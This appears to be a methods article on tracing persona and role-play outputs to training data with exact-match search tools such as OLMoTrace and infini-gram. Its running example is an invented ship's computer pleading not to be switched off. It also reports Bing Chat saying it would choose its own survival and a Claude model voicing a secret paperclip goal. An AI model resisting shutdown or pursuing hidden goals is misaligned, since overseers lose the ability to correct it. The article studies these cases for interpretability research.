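# Exact-match corpus search for tracing persona and role-play outputs to pretraining text

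## What it would mean for a role-played line to be copied

Exact-match corpus search checks whether the words a language model produces also appear, in the same order, in its training text. It works only where developers have published that text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs this check over trillions of words within a few seconds. Role-play is a hard case for the method. When a model speaks as a pirate or a ship's computer, it may be copying lines from a novel or film script. Or it may have learned how such characters talk and be writing new lines, which can look exactly like copied ones.

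### How a model comes to speak as a character

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens $w_1 \dots w_n$, it computes a probability for each possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The steps are the same for a line from *Hamlet* and a sentence nobody has ever written, and the procedure doesn't label text as copied or new.

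Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across a corpus of books, web pages, forum threads and code. This produces a base model. In post-training, they shape the base model into an assistant using much smaller sets of example dialogues and judgements of which replies are better.

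A persona is the character, human or artificial, whose voice and traits a text presents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict what the person will write. Role-play output is the text a model writes while speaking as a persona.

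In an invented exchange, a user tells a model to speak as Orrin, the computer of a survey ship eleven years out from Earth. Writing as the captain, the user then says that the crew will switch Orrin off at noon. The model replies, "I have watched over your sleep for eleven years, Captain. Let me see the harbour lights before you do this." Anyone who has watched a film with a doomed computer in it will feel that they've heard this somewhere, whether or not they have.

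### Three explanations of the reply

The reply could be copied from a story in the pretraining corpus in which a machine says these words, which the model reproduces when given a similar scene. It could also combine copied pieces, such as one clause from a space opera and the next from a sailor's memoir.

The line could be abstract imitation. In that case, the model has learned from many stories that ship's computers under threat plead, mention past service, and stall, and it produces new wording to fit that pattern.

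Alternatively, the model could contain something closer to a planner, an internal model of an agent whose goal is to stay switched on and that works out which words would persuade this particular captain. The sentiment would then be a means to that goal, and a colder captain would get a different speech. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes much the same range of possibilities for role-play.

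If the model copied the line, a search should find a long unbroken match, perhaps the whole second sentence, in one document or several reprints of it, and the surrounding text should be a similar scene. Piecemeal copying should leave a few medium-length matches in unrelated documents, with noticeable breaks where the pieces join. Abstract imitation should leave only short, generic matches such as "for eleven years" or "before you do this", which appear in documents on any subject. The corpus should still contain many scenes in which a machine begs for its life, but an exact-match search will miss them because they share no distinctive wording with the reply.

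Planning would produce the same short, dull matches, so even a perfect search over a complete corpus could not distinguish a new plea composed by a planner from one composed by an imitator. Changing what the captain cares about and checking whether the plea changes sensibly with it might help distinguish them. Even that would be weak evidence, because fiction is full of characters who adjust their pleas to the listener, and an imitator could have learned to do the same.

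Real replies will often mix these. A model may open with a famous film line and continue in new words, or a planner may use a quotation because it fits the plan. So it makes more sense to ask whether each stretch of a reply is a copy than whether the whole reply is. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that verbatim matches do not explain how a model combined several sources, and gives translation, poetry and reasoning as examples. The same is surely true of invented dialogue.

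Finding no exact match for a role-played line rules out only literal copying from the corpus searched. The search would miss a copy with one name changed, or an imitation of a single story close enough that a human reader would call it plagiarism. The lack of a match also doesn't favour planning over imitation as an explanation for the line.

### Dialogue agents as role-players

Much of the reason for expecting abstract imitation comes from the account of dialogue systems in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). To turn a base model into a conversational system, developers use software that inserts a hidden dialogue prompt before the user's first message. The prompt contains a preamble describing the character and some sample dialogue, with the speaker's name before each line. The model then continues this text as it would any other. Shanahan, McDonell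 and Reynolds argue that if the model has generalised well from its training data, the most plausible continuation is what someone fitting the description would say.

The novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts in the corpus supply the roles a model can play. One stock character is the machine that turns on humans to protect itself, and "Role play with large language models" cites *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina* as examples. The paper uses this to explain an incident in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Orrin's plea would have the same explanation.

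They then correct their own metaphor. An actor studies one part in advance, whereas a dialogue agent is more like an improviser who hasn't settled who the character is. At each point the model supports a distribution of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and every new line narrows it. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the object, and then regenerates the last answer. The model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because no object was fixed at the start. Orrin's reply is likewise one draw among many. The next draw might be cold, or murderous, or a straight quotation, so a corpus search on a single reply is weak evidence of how often the model copies.

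The role-play account does not by itself predict that Orrin's line is new. If the prompt closely resembles a famous scene, and the corpus holds many copies of that scene, then the most probable continuation is the next line of the script, and the model stays in character by reciting it. The further a prompt is from any particular passage, the less there is to recite, and a prompt about an invented ship with an invented computer is fairly far from any. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models and say it is unclear how later fine-tuning affects the metaphor.

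### Selecting one persona from many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) address that gap in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining (real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems), and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they don't claim the idea is original, tracing it through several earlier writers, including Shanahan.

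In one of their examples, they began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a fragment of private reasoning about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that its goal was making paperclips, the standard goal of the runaway machine in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged this particular goal, and conclude that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining text. That seems right about the source of the idea, but it doesn't settle whether the wording was copied. A phrase as short as "making paperclips" would match the corpus whether or not the model had copied it.

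Marks and colleagues' evidence from inside the models supports abstraction more clearly. Researchers can isolate patterns of internal activity, called features, that respond to a concept. Features for sarcasm or secrecy that are active when the model reads about people with those traits also produce the trait in the Assistant when researchers inject them. A feature that responds to sarcasm across many unrelated passages is unlikely to be a stored copy of any one of them. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest for present methods to interpret, which would bias the evidence towards their hypothesis.

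In an earlier experiment, researchers asked an assistant to repeat a single word many times, until the output broke down into text resembling pretraining data. One interpretation is that the persona had collapsed and the model had gone back to simply continuing text. If so, copied text may be easier to obtain when a model drops its character than when it stays in character, but one unusual case is weak evidence for this.

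The hypothesis leaves the question of planning open. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from one on which the model itself has goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, to one on which the model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the simulated character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model usually split about evenly. Something like a preference had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues can explain this either as goals in the model or as the Assistant's traits leaking into other text, and they don't think the result settles the question. It is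 still the kind of evidence that bears on planning, and a corpus search could not have produced it.

Minder and colleagues tested a related claim by inserting short first-person reflections, written to express a fixed set of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They then gave every model the same post-training. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining chose fewer misaligned options in moral dilemmas than models trained on them only at the end. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for one of 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. Recited wording can hardly explain the difference, because training never targeted these dilemmas and the researchers scored the probability of each option rather than any written answer. The benefits shrank when the post-training data did not match the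 implanted persona. Still, that persona appeared in some 51 million documents, which makes it very different from Orrin, whom a model would have to assemble from scattered fiction.

### Occurrence, memorisation and cause

Suppose a search finds Orrin's line in an old novel. The match shows that the line is in the corpus. We would need further evidence to conclude that the model memorised it, and separate evidence to conclude that the model wrote it because of that novel.

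Whether a line occurs in a corpus depends only on the corpus, not on any model trained on it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes Claude telling staff that it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie." That phrase, or most of it, presumably appears on many clothing pages, but this wouldn't be enough to conclude that Claude copied it from one.

Memorisation refers to a model's ability to reproduce a text. The usual check is a completion test, in which a researcher gives the model the first half of a passage and checks whether its most probable continuation matches the second half token for token. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use "extraction" only when the model completes the passage and someone has confirmed that the passage was in the training data.

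In one study, researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token document openings that each model could complete exactly, 151,598 of them for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact occurrence from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. When the researchers searched the original data for a small random sample of these passages, they found near-duplicates of every one. A stricter filter, which removed any stretch sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target, cut the share to about 1%, and the remaining completions tended to be predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of creative generalisation. So if a model recites a long speech as Orrin and an exact-match search finds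 nothing, the first explanation to consider is a slightly different copy in the training data, well before invention.

Text can also be in the corpus without the model being able to reproduce it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for memorised documents in the training data of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found many, especially software licences and other boilerplate. That fits *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which reports that most measures of memorisation rise strongly with the number of times a text occurs. A line that appears only in one obscure novel is therefore unlikely to be reproduced.

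Cause is a question about what would have happened otherwise. Zhang and colleagues build it into their definition of memorisation. Train many models on random subsets $S$ of the data, let $M(S, x)$ measure how well a model trained on $S$ predicts document $x$, and compare the models that saw $x$ with those that did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(S, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(S, x)]$$

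A stock phrase scores near zero because models learn it from other documents whether or not they are trained on this one. The same subtraction estimates how much document $x$ contributed to some other text $y$ if we measure how well the models predict $y$ instead of $x$.

Applied to Orrin's line, this means that whether a document contains the line doesn't settle whether it influenced the reply. If the line appears in four hundred copies of the novel, removing any one copy would change almost nothing, though together the copies may be the whole reason for the reply. An essay on why machines might resist being switched off could have shifted the reply considerably while sharing no distinctive phrase with it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues treat shared wording as a sign that a document probably influenced the output, but they warn users of their tool not to assume that the documents it retrieves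 caused the output.

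## Choosing the model, the corpus and the role-play prompts

The method needs a model whose developers have published all of its training data, because a search that finds nothing means little if it covered only part of that data. Finding Orrin's plea in a novel is informative even when the rest of the corpus is missing. But if the search finds no match, the plea may still come from a novel in the part that nobody could search.

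Few developers release their pretraining data. Many release only the model's parameters, which makes the model "open-weight". In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases against 24 criteria for documenting pretraining. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criterion for replicable data, while all 14 that they class as open source or reproducible did. Only three of those 14 broke the corpus down by subject in enough detail to meet the criteria. A researcher can download such a corpus but will usually have to search it to find out how much fiction it holds.

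Inferring from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text is a poor substitute for searching the corpus. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for doing this, and the best averaged 0.68 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. That score is far too low to settle the origin of one speech.

### Models with searchable training data

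The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are the safest choice for role-play. Between pretraining and post-training, their developers add midtraining, a stage that uses a smaller mix of selected text. According to Shi and colleagues, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 give complete access to the three stages, while the older Pythia and GPT-NeoX releases stop at pretraining. OLMo 3 was trained mainly on Dolma 3, which *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) describes as mostly web pages with some academic PDFs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives its size as 5.93 trillion tokens, with another 150 billion for midtraining and long-document training and 45 billion for post-training.

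Comma v0.1-2T is a 7-billion-parameter base model whose training set holds 463.6 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built exact-match indexes for this set and for Dolma 3. Comma's corpus is much smaller than Dolma 3, which makes it easier to index. However, it shouldn't contain the full text of most recent novels and film scripts, because they are under copyright, so Comma suits characters from old books better than characters from films.

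SmolLM and SmolLM2 are small models with fully public pretraining corpora. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) released about 20 terabytes of text and index files for them with *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. That index finds passages with similar meaning, so exact-match search requires building a different one. For the later SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during post-training.

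Two releases from autumn 2026 may have made Shi and colleagues' list out of date. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states that every training dataset is open for download, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints and data mixtures for every major stage. A mixture can be just a list of datasets and proportions, so it's worth checking that each dataset can still be downloaded before building an index.

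A model labelled "open source" may also have pretraining data that outsiders can't search. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, whose pretraining data includes a commercially licensed corpus. The model still meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which allows training data that developers document but cannot share. Because people outside the project can't search that corpus, a line copied from it would look new to them.

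The index also has to match the model release. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces OLMo 2 models with a public index of an older corpus, Dolma v1.7. Dolma has a section of Reddit posts, but Shi and colleagues list no such section among OLMo 2's sources. This could matter a lot for role-play, since the search might trace OLMo 2's outputs to forum dialogue the model was never trained on.

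### What OLMo-2-32B-Instruct read

Liu and colleagues, whose OLMoTrace tool searches the full training data of this chat model, give the following breakdown.

| Stage | Data | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | olmo-mix-1124 | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Midtraining | dolmino-mix-1124 | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | Example replies, preference pairs and checkable tasks | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |
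| Total | | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion |

The midtraining row leaves out sources that already appear in pretraining, so it understates how much text the model read at that stage.

Post-training data is worth searching even though it makes up only about 0.03% of the tokens, because the model learned to hold a conversation from it. Shi and colleagues list WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, among the example replies. Some of those users will have asked for a character, and a model can copy a pirate from an earlier chatbot's reply as easily as from a novel. Liu and colleagues found that a step in a worked mathematics solution matched the post-training data word for word, so a researcher who searched only the pretraining corpus could have called that step new.

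Late training can also have a disproportionately large effect. Barmina and colleagues tested DFM Decoder, a version of Comma. Comma had trained for 2 trillion tokens, and DFM Decoder's developers continued its pretraining for another 30 billion, two-thirds of them from a Danish corpus. When DFM Decoder wrote without a prompt, 11% of its outputs contained a stretch of at least 50 tokens from the Danish corpus, and only 1.9% contained one from the Common Pile. Continued pretraining is only loosely comparable to chat training, but searching only the Common Pile would have missed most of the copying.

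Post-training preference data pairs a better reply with a worse one, and training pushes the model away from the worse one, so a match there is weak evidence of copying. The data can also differ between sizes of the same model. *Influential Training Data Retrieval* lists separate preference sets for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Barmina and colleagues used only base models because matches from a chat model would mix the effects of pretraining and post-training. A role-play study can't avoid chat models so easily, but it can run the base and chat versions on equivalent prompts and record which training stage each match comes from.

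### Checking for the character's source text

Before testing whether a model copies a character's lines, a researcher should check whether those lines are in the pretraining corpus. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) defines a useful statistic for this. The paper studies how to make a trained model stop reproducing a song or book, which required finding where the work's text appears in the corpus.

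Take a work $w$ of $m$ words. Let $s_{i,n}$ be the stretch of $n$ words starting at word $i$, with its punctuation and spacing, and let $C(s_{i,n})$ be the number of times it occurs in the corpus. Coverage at threshold $N$ is

$$\text{cov}_{\ge N}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i,n : n \ge N,\; i \le j < i+n,\; C(s_{i,n}) > 0\big]$$

Coverage is the share of word positions that lie inside a matching stretch of at least $N$ words. If the only match in a 20-word speech is eight words long, coverage is 40% for $N=5$ and zero for $N=9$. Any longer match is made of overlapping $N$-word matches, so checking every stretch of exactly $N$ words gives the same result.

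The choice of $N$ greatly affects how strong a match is as evidence. Jha and colleagues searched a sample of OLMo 3's midtraining data for the songs and books in their collection, and 98.6% of the works had at least one five-word match. A five-word match is therefore almost no evidence that a work is in the data. Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" had 94.2% coverage at five words and 56.4% at 25, with matches in at least 147 documents, and the coverage at 25 words is much harder to explain by chance. In a January 2025 snapshot of the web, Morgan Wallen's "Smile", released on 31 December 2024, had 100% coverage even at 50 words. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" had about 20% coverage at seven words in midtraining data older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

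They give no coverage percentage for any book. For Poe's poems and *The Communist Manifesto*, they plot how many corpus matches overlap each word, alongside the highest probability the model assigns to the surrounding text. The peaks tend to coincide, for example at the refrain of "A Dream Within a Dream". They also say that books enter a corpus mainly through commentary and excerpts rather than as full copies. If that is right, a character's best-known speech may appear hundreds of times in a corpus that lacks the rest of the novel. An average over the whole book would hide this, so it makes more sense to compute coverage scene by scene.

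With $N=25$, a ten-word reply counts only if the text around it matches too, so the researcher should also search for each short line by itself. Differences in capitals, spacing or line breaks can also prevent a match. Scripts print the speaker's name between speeches and subtitle files put time codes inside them, so a scene may be in the corpus and still score low. Searching for the text in more than one layout helps.

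Low coverage in a sample doesn't show that a work is absent from the full corpus. Jha and colleagues also used about 11% of Dolma 3, made up of five topic sections that include literature and entertainment. Those sections are a sensible place to start looking for a character, but other sections may also contain relevant text.

### Where characters' lines are found

Character dialogue could be in whole books, film scripts, subtitle files, fan fiction, quotation pages or role-play forums. Shi and colleagues' list of OLMo 2's pretraining sources includes web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia with Wikibooks, but no dedicated collection of novels, scripts or subtitles, so most of the dialogue in its pretraining data must have come from ordinary web pages.

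When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, Liu and colleagues traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Many readers will know the line from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*. The search found a place where the line occurs, which may not be where it originated.

Copies also turn up in unexpected places. Jha and colleagues found the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, as filler text in a programming answer, and in a restaurant review. Famous film lines presumably spread the same way. A quotation page may repeat a line hundreds of times without its scene, which could teach a model the line but not the exchange around it. Forum role-play contains new lines in a known character's voice that appear in no edition of the source. A researcher who compared replies only with the published script would miss copies of these lines, which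 is another reason to search the whole corpus.

### Four prompt conditions

A raw count of matches from one role-played character's output is hard to interpret, because any fluent English matches a large corpus to some extent. Comparing outputs from four kinds of prompt helps. The examples here use HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In the published-character condition, the model plays HAL in the film scene where an astronaut disconnects the computer. The prompt names the character and describes the scene but quotes none of the dialogue. The model should be more likely to recite HAL's lines in this condition than in any other.

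The out-of-plot condition keeps HAL's name, his manner and the threat of shutdown, but moves him to a seaside hotel, where he runs the heating and the owner plans to replace him with a thermostat. The script has no next line for this scene. Fewer long matches than with the published scene would suggest that the published scene was prompting recitation.

The invented-character condition uses Orrin, a ship's computer with HAL's calm and courtesy, in the same shipboard scene. If Orrin's replies contain as much matching text as HAL's, the famous name adds little. Testing Orrin in the hotel as well would be better, because otherwise he differs from the out-of-plot HAL in both name and setting. The corpus also needs to be searched for his name and description, in case someone has already written about a ship's computer called Orrin.

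In the no-persona condition, the model writes about the same subject in its ordinary voice, for example explaining to a captain why he might delay switching off a ship's computer. It must still get a prompt of similar length, because an empty prompt would be a poor baseline for Orrin. Barmina and colleagues found that, in three of four pairings of model and corpus, base models given no prompt reproduced about as much training text as models given the opening of a training document, or more. Much of it was licences, code and templates.

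The prompts have to match in subject for a similar reason. Barmina and colleagues found that sentences closer to the training data produced more long matches than everyday sentences in all four pairings. The output from a no-persona prompt about tax returns might overlap less with the corpus than the HAL output simply because the corpus covers tax differently.

None of their prompts asked for role-play. They note that ordinary use includes prompts that mention a document's title, topic or author without quoting it, but leave these for future work. A request to speak as HAL is very close to such a prompt, so their low rates for everyday sentences may not apply to role-play.

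Each prompt should produce several replies, because a match may appear in only some of them. Barmina and colleagues sampled ten per prompt, each at most 256 tokens long. With everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of individual replies contained a match of at least 50 tokens, but 3.3% to 7.2% of prompts produced at least one such reply among their ten.

The prompt set works only if the model has learned about the character, since otherwise HAL is no different from an invented computer. A few factual questions about the film, asked in a separate conversation, will show whether the model has. For Comma, Frankenstein's creature pleading with his maker would be a better choice than HAL, if the coverage check finds the novel in the corpus.

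### Looking up the prompts first

A natural-looking prompt can itself be training text. The model may then continue the document it came from, so a test of ordinary behaviour becomes a test of memorisation. Barmina and colleagues took 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and searched the corpora for each one before using it. They dropped 826 sentences for Dolma 3 and 358 for the Common Pile because the whole sentence already appeared there.

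Role-play prompts need a stricter check. A paragraph describing HAL's situation will almost never occur whole in any corpus, so it would pass this test even if one of its sentences was copied from the script. The researcher should look up each sentence separately and reword any that match. Matches shorter than a sentence matter too. The sentences that passed Barmina and colleagues' filter still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the corpus on average, and one shared a run of 49. Runs of a few common words are unavoidable, but a long run from a scene with the same character is worth rewriting. The researcher should also check any sample dialogue in a hidden preamble.

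Character names are an exception because the published-character condition requires them. When a prompt names a character, the researcher should search only the reply and exclude any phrase it repeats from the prompt.

### Web snapshots for closed models

Most people who role-play with a chatbot use a closed model, whose training corpus researchers can't search. Researchers can instead compare the model's replies with a large snapshot of the web. Barmina and colleagues describe work by Aerni and colleagues (2025) that compared chat models' outputs with 10 terabytes of web text. Jha and colleagues used a January 2025 web snapshot of about 9 trillion tokens, which already has an exact-match index.

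A long match in a snapshot shows that the words exist outside the model. If the page is older than the model, the match is good evidence that the model didn't invent the wording. A match to a full speech from a known script would be hard to explain by chance. But a match doesn't show that the developer trained on that page.

The date of the corpus matters because a snapshot newer than the training data can contain text the model never saw. Jha and colleagues report a knowledge cutoff of December 2024 for the OLMo 3 data they searched, and "Smile" came out on the last day of that month. The web snapshot, taken weeks later, contained the complete lyrics. Someone who substituted it for the older training data would conclude that the whole song was available to the model. For chatbots, a recent page may also contain the model's own earlier output, pasted there by a user.

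Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because the snapshot may lack licensed books, private post-training conversations and synthetic text, any of which could contain the line. Barmina and colleagues therefore treat overlap with a snapshot as a lower bound on overlap with the real training data. This is reasonable for missing text, but a snapshot also includes pages that the developer filtered out or never collected, so the measured overlap can also be too high.

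## How the exact-match search works

A role-played reply of 200 tokens contains 20,100 stretches of one or more tokens, and a tracing tool must find which of them occur in the corpus. Reading through several trillion tokens for each stretch would take far too long. Search tools instead sort the corpus once beforehand to build a corpus index, a data structure in which software can find any string quickly.

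### Sorting the corpus

The index behind OLMoTrace is a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from some position to the end of the corpus, so a corpus of seven words has seven suffixes. To build the array, software sorts the suffixes alphabetically and records where each one starts. For the corpus "we will go home we will stay", with the words numbered from 0 to 6, the result is:

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
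|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 2 | go home we will stay |
| 1 | 3 | home we will stay |
| 2 | 6 | stay |
| 3 | 0 | we will go home we will stay |
| 4 | 4 | we will stay |
| 5 | 1 | will go home we will stay |
| 6 | 5 | will stay |

The middle column (2, 3, 6, 0, 4, 1, 5) is the suffix array. It holds only positions, because the software can read the words from the corpus.

Suffixes that begin with the same words end up next to each other. "We will" occurs twice in this corpus, and its two suffixes are at ranks 3 and 4. To count a phrase, the software only has to find the first and last ranks whose suffixes begin with it. The positions at the ranks from first to last show where the phrase occurs. The software finds each of the two ranks by binary search. It compares the phrase with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the rank, and repeats. Each search takes at most three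 comparisons for seven entries and about 40 for a trillion.

Suppose a model writes "we will leave", and only part of that phrase is in the corpus. A tracing tool has to find the longest match from each starting word. It could look up "we", then "we will", then "we will leave", and stop at the first failure, but Liu and colleagues found a way to do it with one lookup per starting word. When a search for the whole phrase fails, it still ends at the place in the sorted list where the phrase would go. The longest match is the longest opening part of the phrase that also begins one of the entries on either side of that place.

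The search for "we will leave" starts in the middle, at rank 3, which begins "we will go". "Leave" comes after "go" in the alphabet, so the search moves down to rank 5, "will go home...". That entry comes after the phrase, so the search moves up to rank 4, "we will stay", which also comes after it. The phrase would therefore go between ranks 3 and 4. Both entries begin with "we will", so that is the longest match starting from "we". The other two lookups work the same way.

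| Lookup | Neighbours in the sorted list | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| we will leave | "we will go home..." and "we will stay" | "we will", 2 words |
| will leave | "will go home..." and "will stay" | "will", 1 word |
| leave | "home we will stay" and "stay" | none, 0 words |

Only the neighbouring entries need checking. Suppose some suffix shares its first $k$ words with the phrase. All the suffixes that begin with those $k$ words form one unbroken block, and the phrase would go inside that block or at its edge. At least one neighbour is therefore in the block and shares those $k$ words too.

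The software keeps only maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the corpus and aren't part of a longer such stretch. To find them, it goes through the matches in order of starting position and keeps a match only if it ends later than every match before it. For example, "will" starts after "we will" but ends at the same word, so the software keeps only "we will".

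### Infini-gram

OLMoTrace runs these lookups on infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora. Liu, Min and colleagues (*Infini-gram*, 2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Infini-gram works on tokens instead of words and stores each token as a number. It sorts suffixes by these numbers rather than alphabetically, which works because a suffix array needs only some fixed order.

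The index takes 7 bytes per token. Two bytes hold the token's number, which is enough for a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, and five hold its entry in the suffix array. Five bytes can distinguish about 1.1 trillion byte positions, and each token takes up two of them, so one suffix array can cover slightly more than 500 billion tokens. Infini-gram splits larger corpora into pieces called shards and builds a suffix array for each. This also reduces the memory needed to build the index, because the software has to hold a shard's whole text in memory while sorting it. To count a phrase, infini-gram searches all the shards at the same time and adds up the counts.

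On RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took 19 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase was 5 tokens long or 1,000. Length makes little difference because most of the time is spent reading from disk, and each read fetches about 4,000 bytes however long the phrase is. The search needs no graphics processor, and it needs little memory because the index stays on disk.

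Counts from separate indexes can also be added together, as long as the indexes use the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and don't share documents. A researcher studying role-play can therefore index the pretraining and post-training data separately, search both, and know which stage each match came from.

A researcher who studies OLMo 2 may not have to build an index. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation page lists the indexes that anyone can query online, which include the full training data of the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter chat versions of OLMo 2. It lists no index of Dolma 3, the corpus for OLMo 3.

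The online service also accepts two phrases joined by AND, and returns documents in which they occur within 100 tokens of each other, or up to 1,000 on request. This is useful for dialogue, where two lines of a copied exchange may match only separately because the script has a speaker's name between them. An AND query can find the documents that contain both. It works best with distinctive lines, because if a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service by default checks only a sample of them and may report no result for a pair that does occur together.

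The search matches whole tokens, so a query for "a" counts the word "a" but not the letter inside other words. The same word can also have two different tokens, depending on whether a space or a quotation mark comes before it, so a search for a line of dialogue may miss copies whose first word follows a different character. Barmina and colleagues dealt with this by looking up each prompt with both versions of its first word. Searching for the line without its first word would also work.

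### Infini-gram mini

For a corpus the size of the web, 7 bytes per token is a lot of disk space. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed structure called an FM-index, which biologists often use to search genetic sequences. The index lists what comes just before each suffix in the corpus, taking the suffixes in sorted order. For the seven-word corpus, the list is "will, go, will, (start), home, we, we".

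The search then works through the phrase from right to left. To find "we will", the software starts with "will", which begins the suffixes at ranks 5 and 6. The list has "we" at both ranks, so "we will" occurs twice. A longer phrase takes one more step for each extra item.

This list contains the same items as the corpus in a different order, so the software can rebuild the original text from it and doesn't have to store the text separately. The list also compresses well. Infini-gram mini keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and works out the others during a search as needed. The whole index is 44% of the size of the text.

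Xu and colleagues describe this as 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix-array index. Liu (2025), who led the work on both infini-gram and OLMoTrace, puts the saving over infini-gram at twelve times in his doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*. The saving looks smaller for the training set of the Pile, an open collection of text, which both engines have indexed. Infini-gram lists it at 383 billion tokens, which at 7 bytes each makes 2.7 terabytes. Infini-gram mini's index takes 0.59 terabytes, about four and a half times less. The 7% seems to be relative to a suffix array with an entry for every byte of text, whereas infini-gram's has one for every token.

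The smaller index is slower to search. Counting a phrase of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, and a query of 1,000 characters takes between 8 and 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. That is fast enough to check whether a character's best-known lines are on the web, but it may be too slow for tracing whole replies. One lookup for each of 458 tokens would take about three minutes at 0.4 seconds each, unless many ran at once.

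Infini-gram mini has one clear advantage for dialogue. It indexes bytes, which in English text are mostly single characters, so a match can start anywhere, even if a space or a quotation mark comes before the line. It also covers a lot of web text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, and Liu's thesis extends this to 83 terabytes, including web crawls from January to July 2025, which could serve as the web snapshots that a study of closed models needs.

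### The cost of indexing Dolma 3

Tracing OLMo 3's outputs at scale requires obtaining or building an index of its corpus. Barmina and colleagues used infini-gram to index the pretraining data, about 6 trillion tokens. The index takes up 52 terabytes of disk, split into 65 shards. Building it took 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours, or about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors.

Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama in about two days on one 128-processor machine, or roughly 4,400 CPU hours per trillion tokens. The newer figure, for Dolma 3, is 10,000 or more, and it is safer to use for planning.

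At 7 bytes per token, 6 trillion tokens should need only 42 terabytes. The index is larger than that, probably because the 6 trillion figure counts OLMo 3 tokens, while the index uses the tokenizer of an older model, Llama 2. That tokenizer has a smaller vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into more tokens. This also affects reporting, because a threshold of 50 Llama 2 tokens covers slightly less text than one of 50 OLMo 3 tokens.

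Comma's training set is far cheaper. Barmina and colleagues indexed it in three parts, each of which took about three hours on 128 processors.

### OLMoTrace's five steps

OLMoTrace highlights stretches of a finished reply and lists training documents that contain them. It works in five steps, and the later ones discard or rearrange much of what the search finds.

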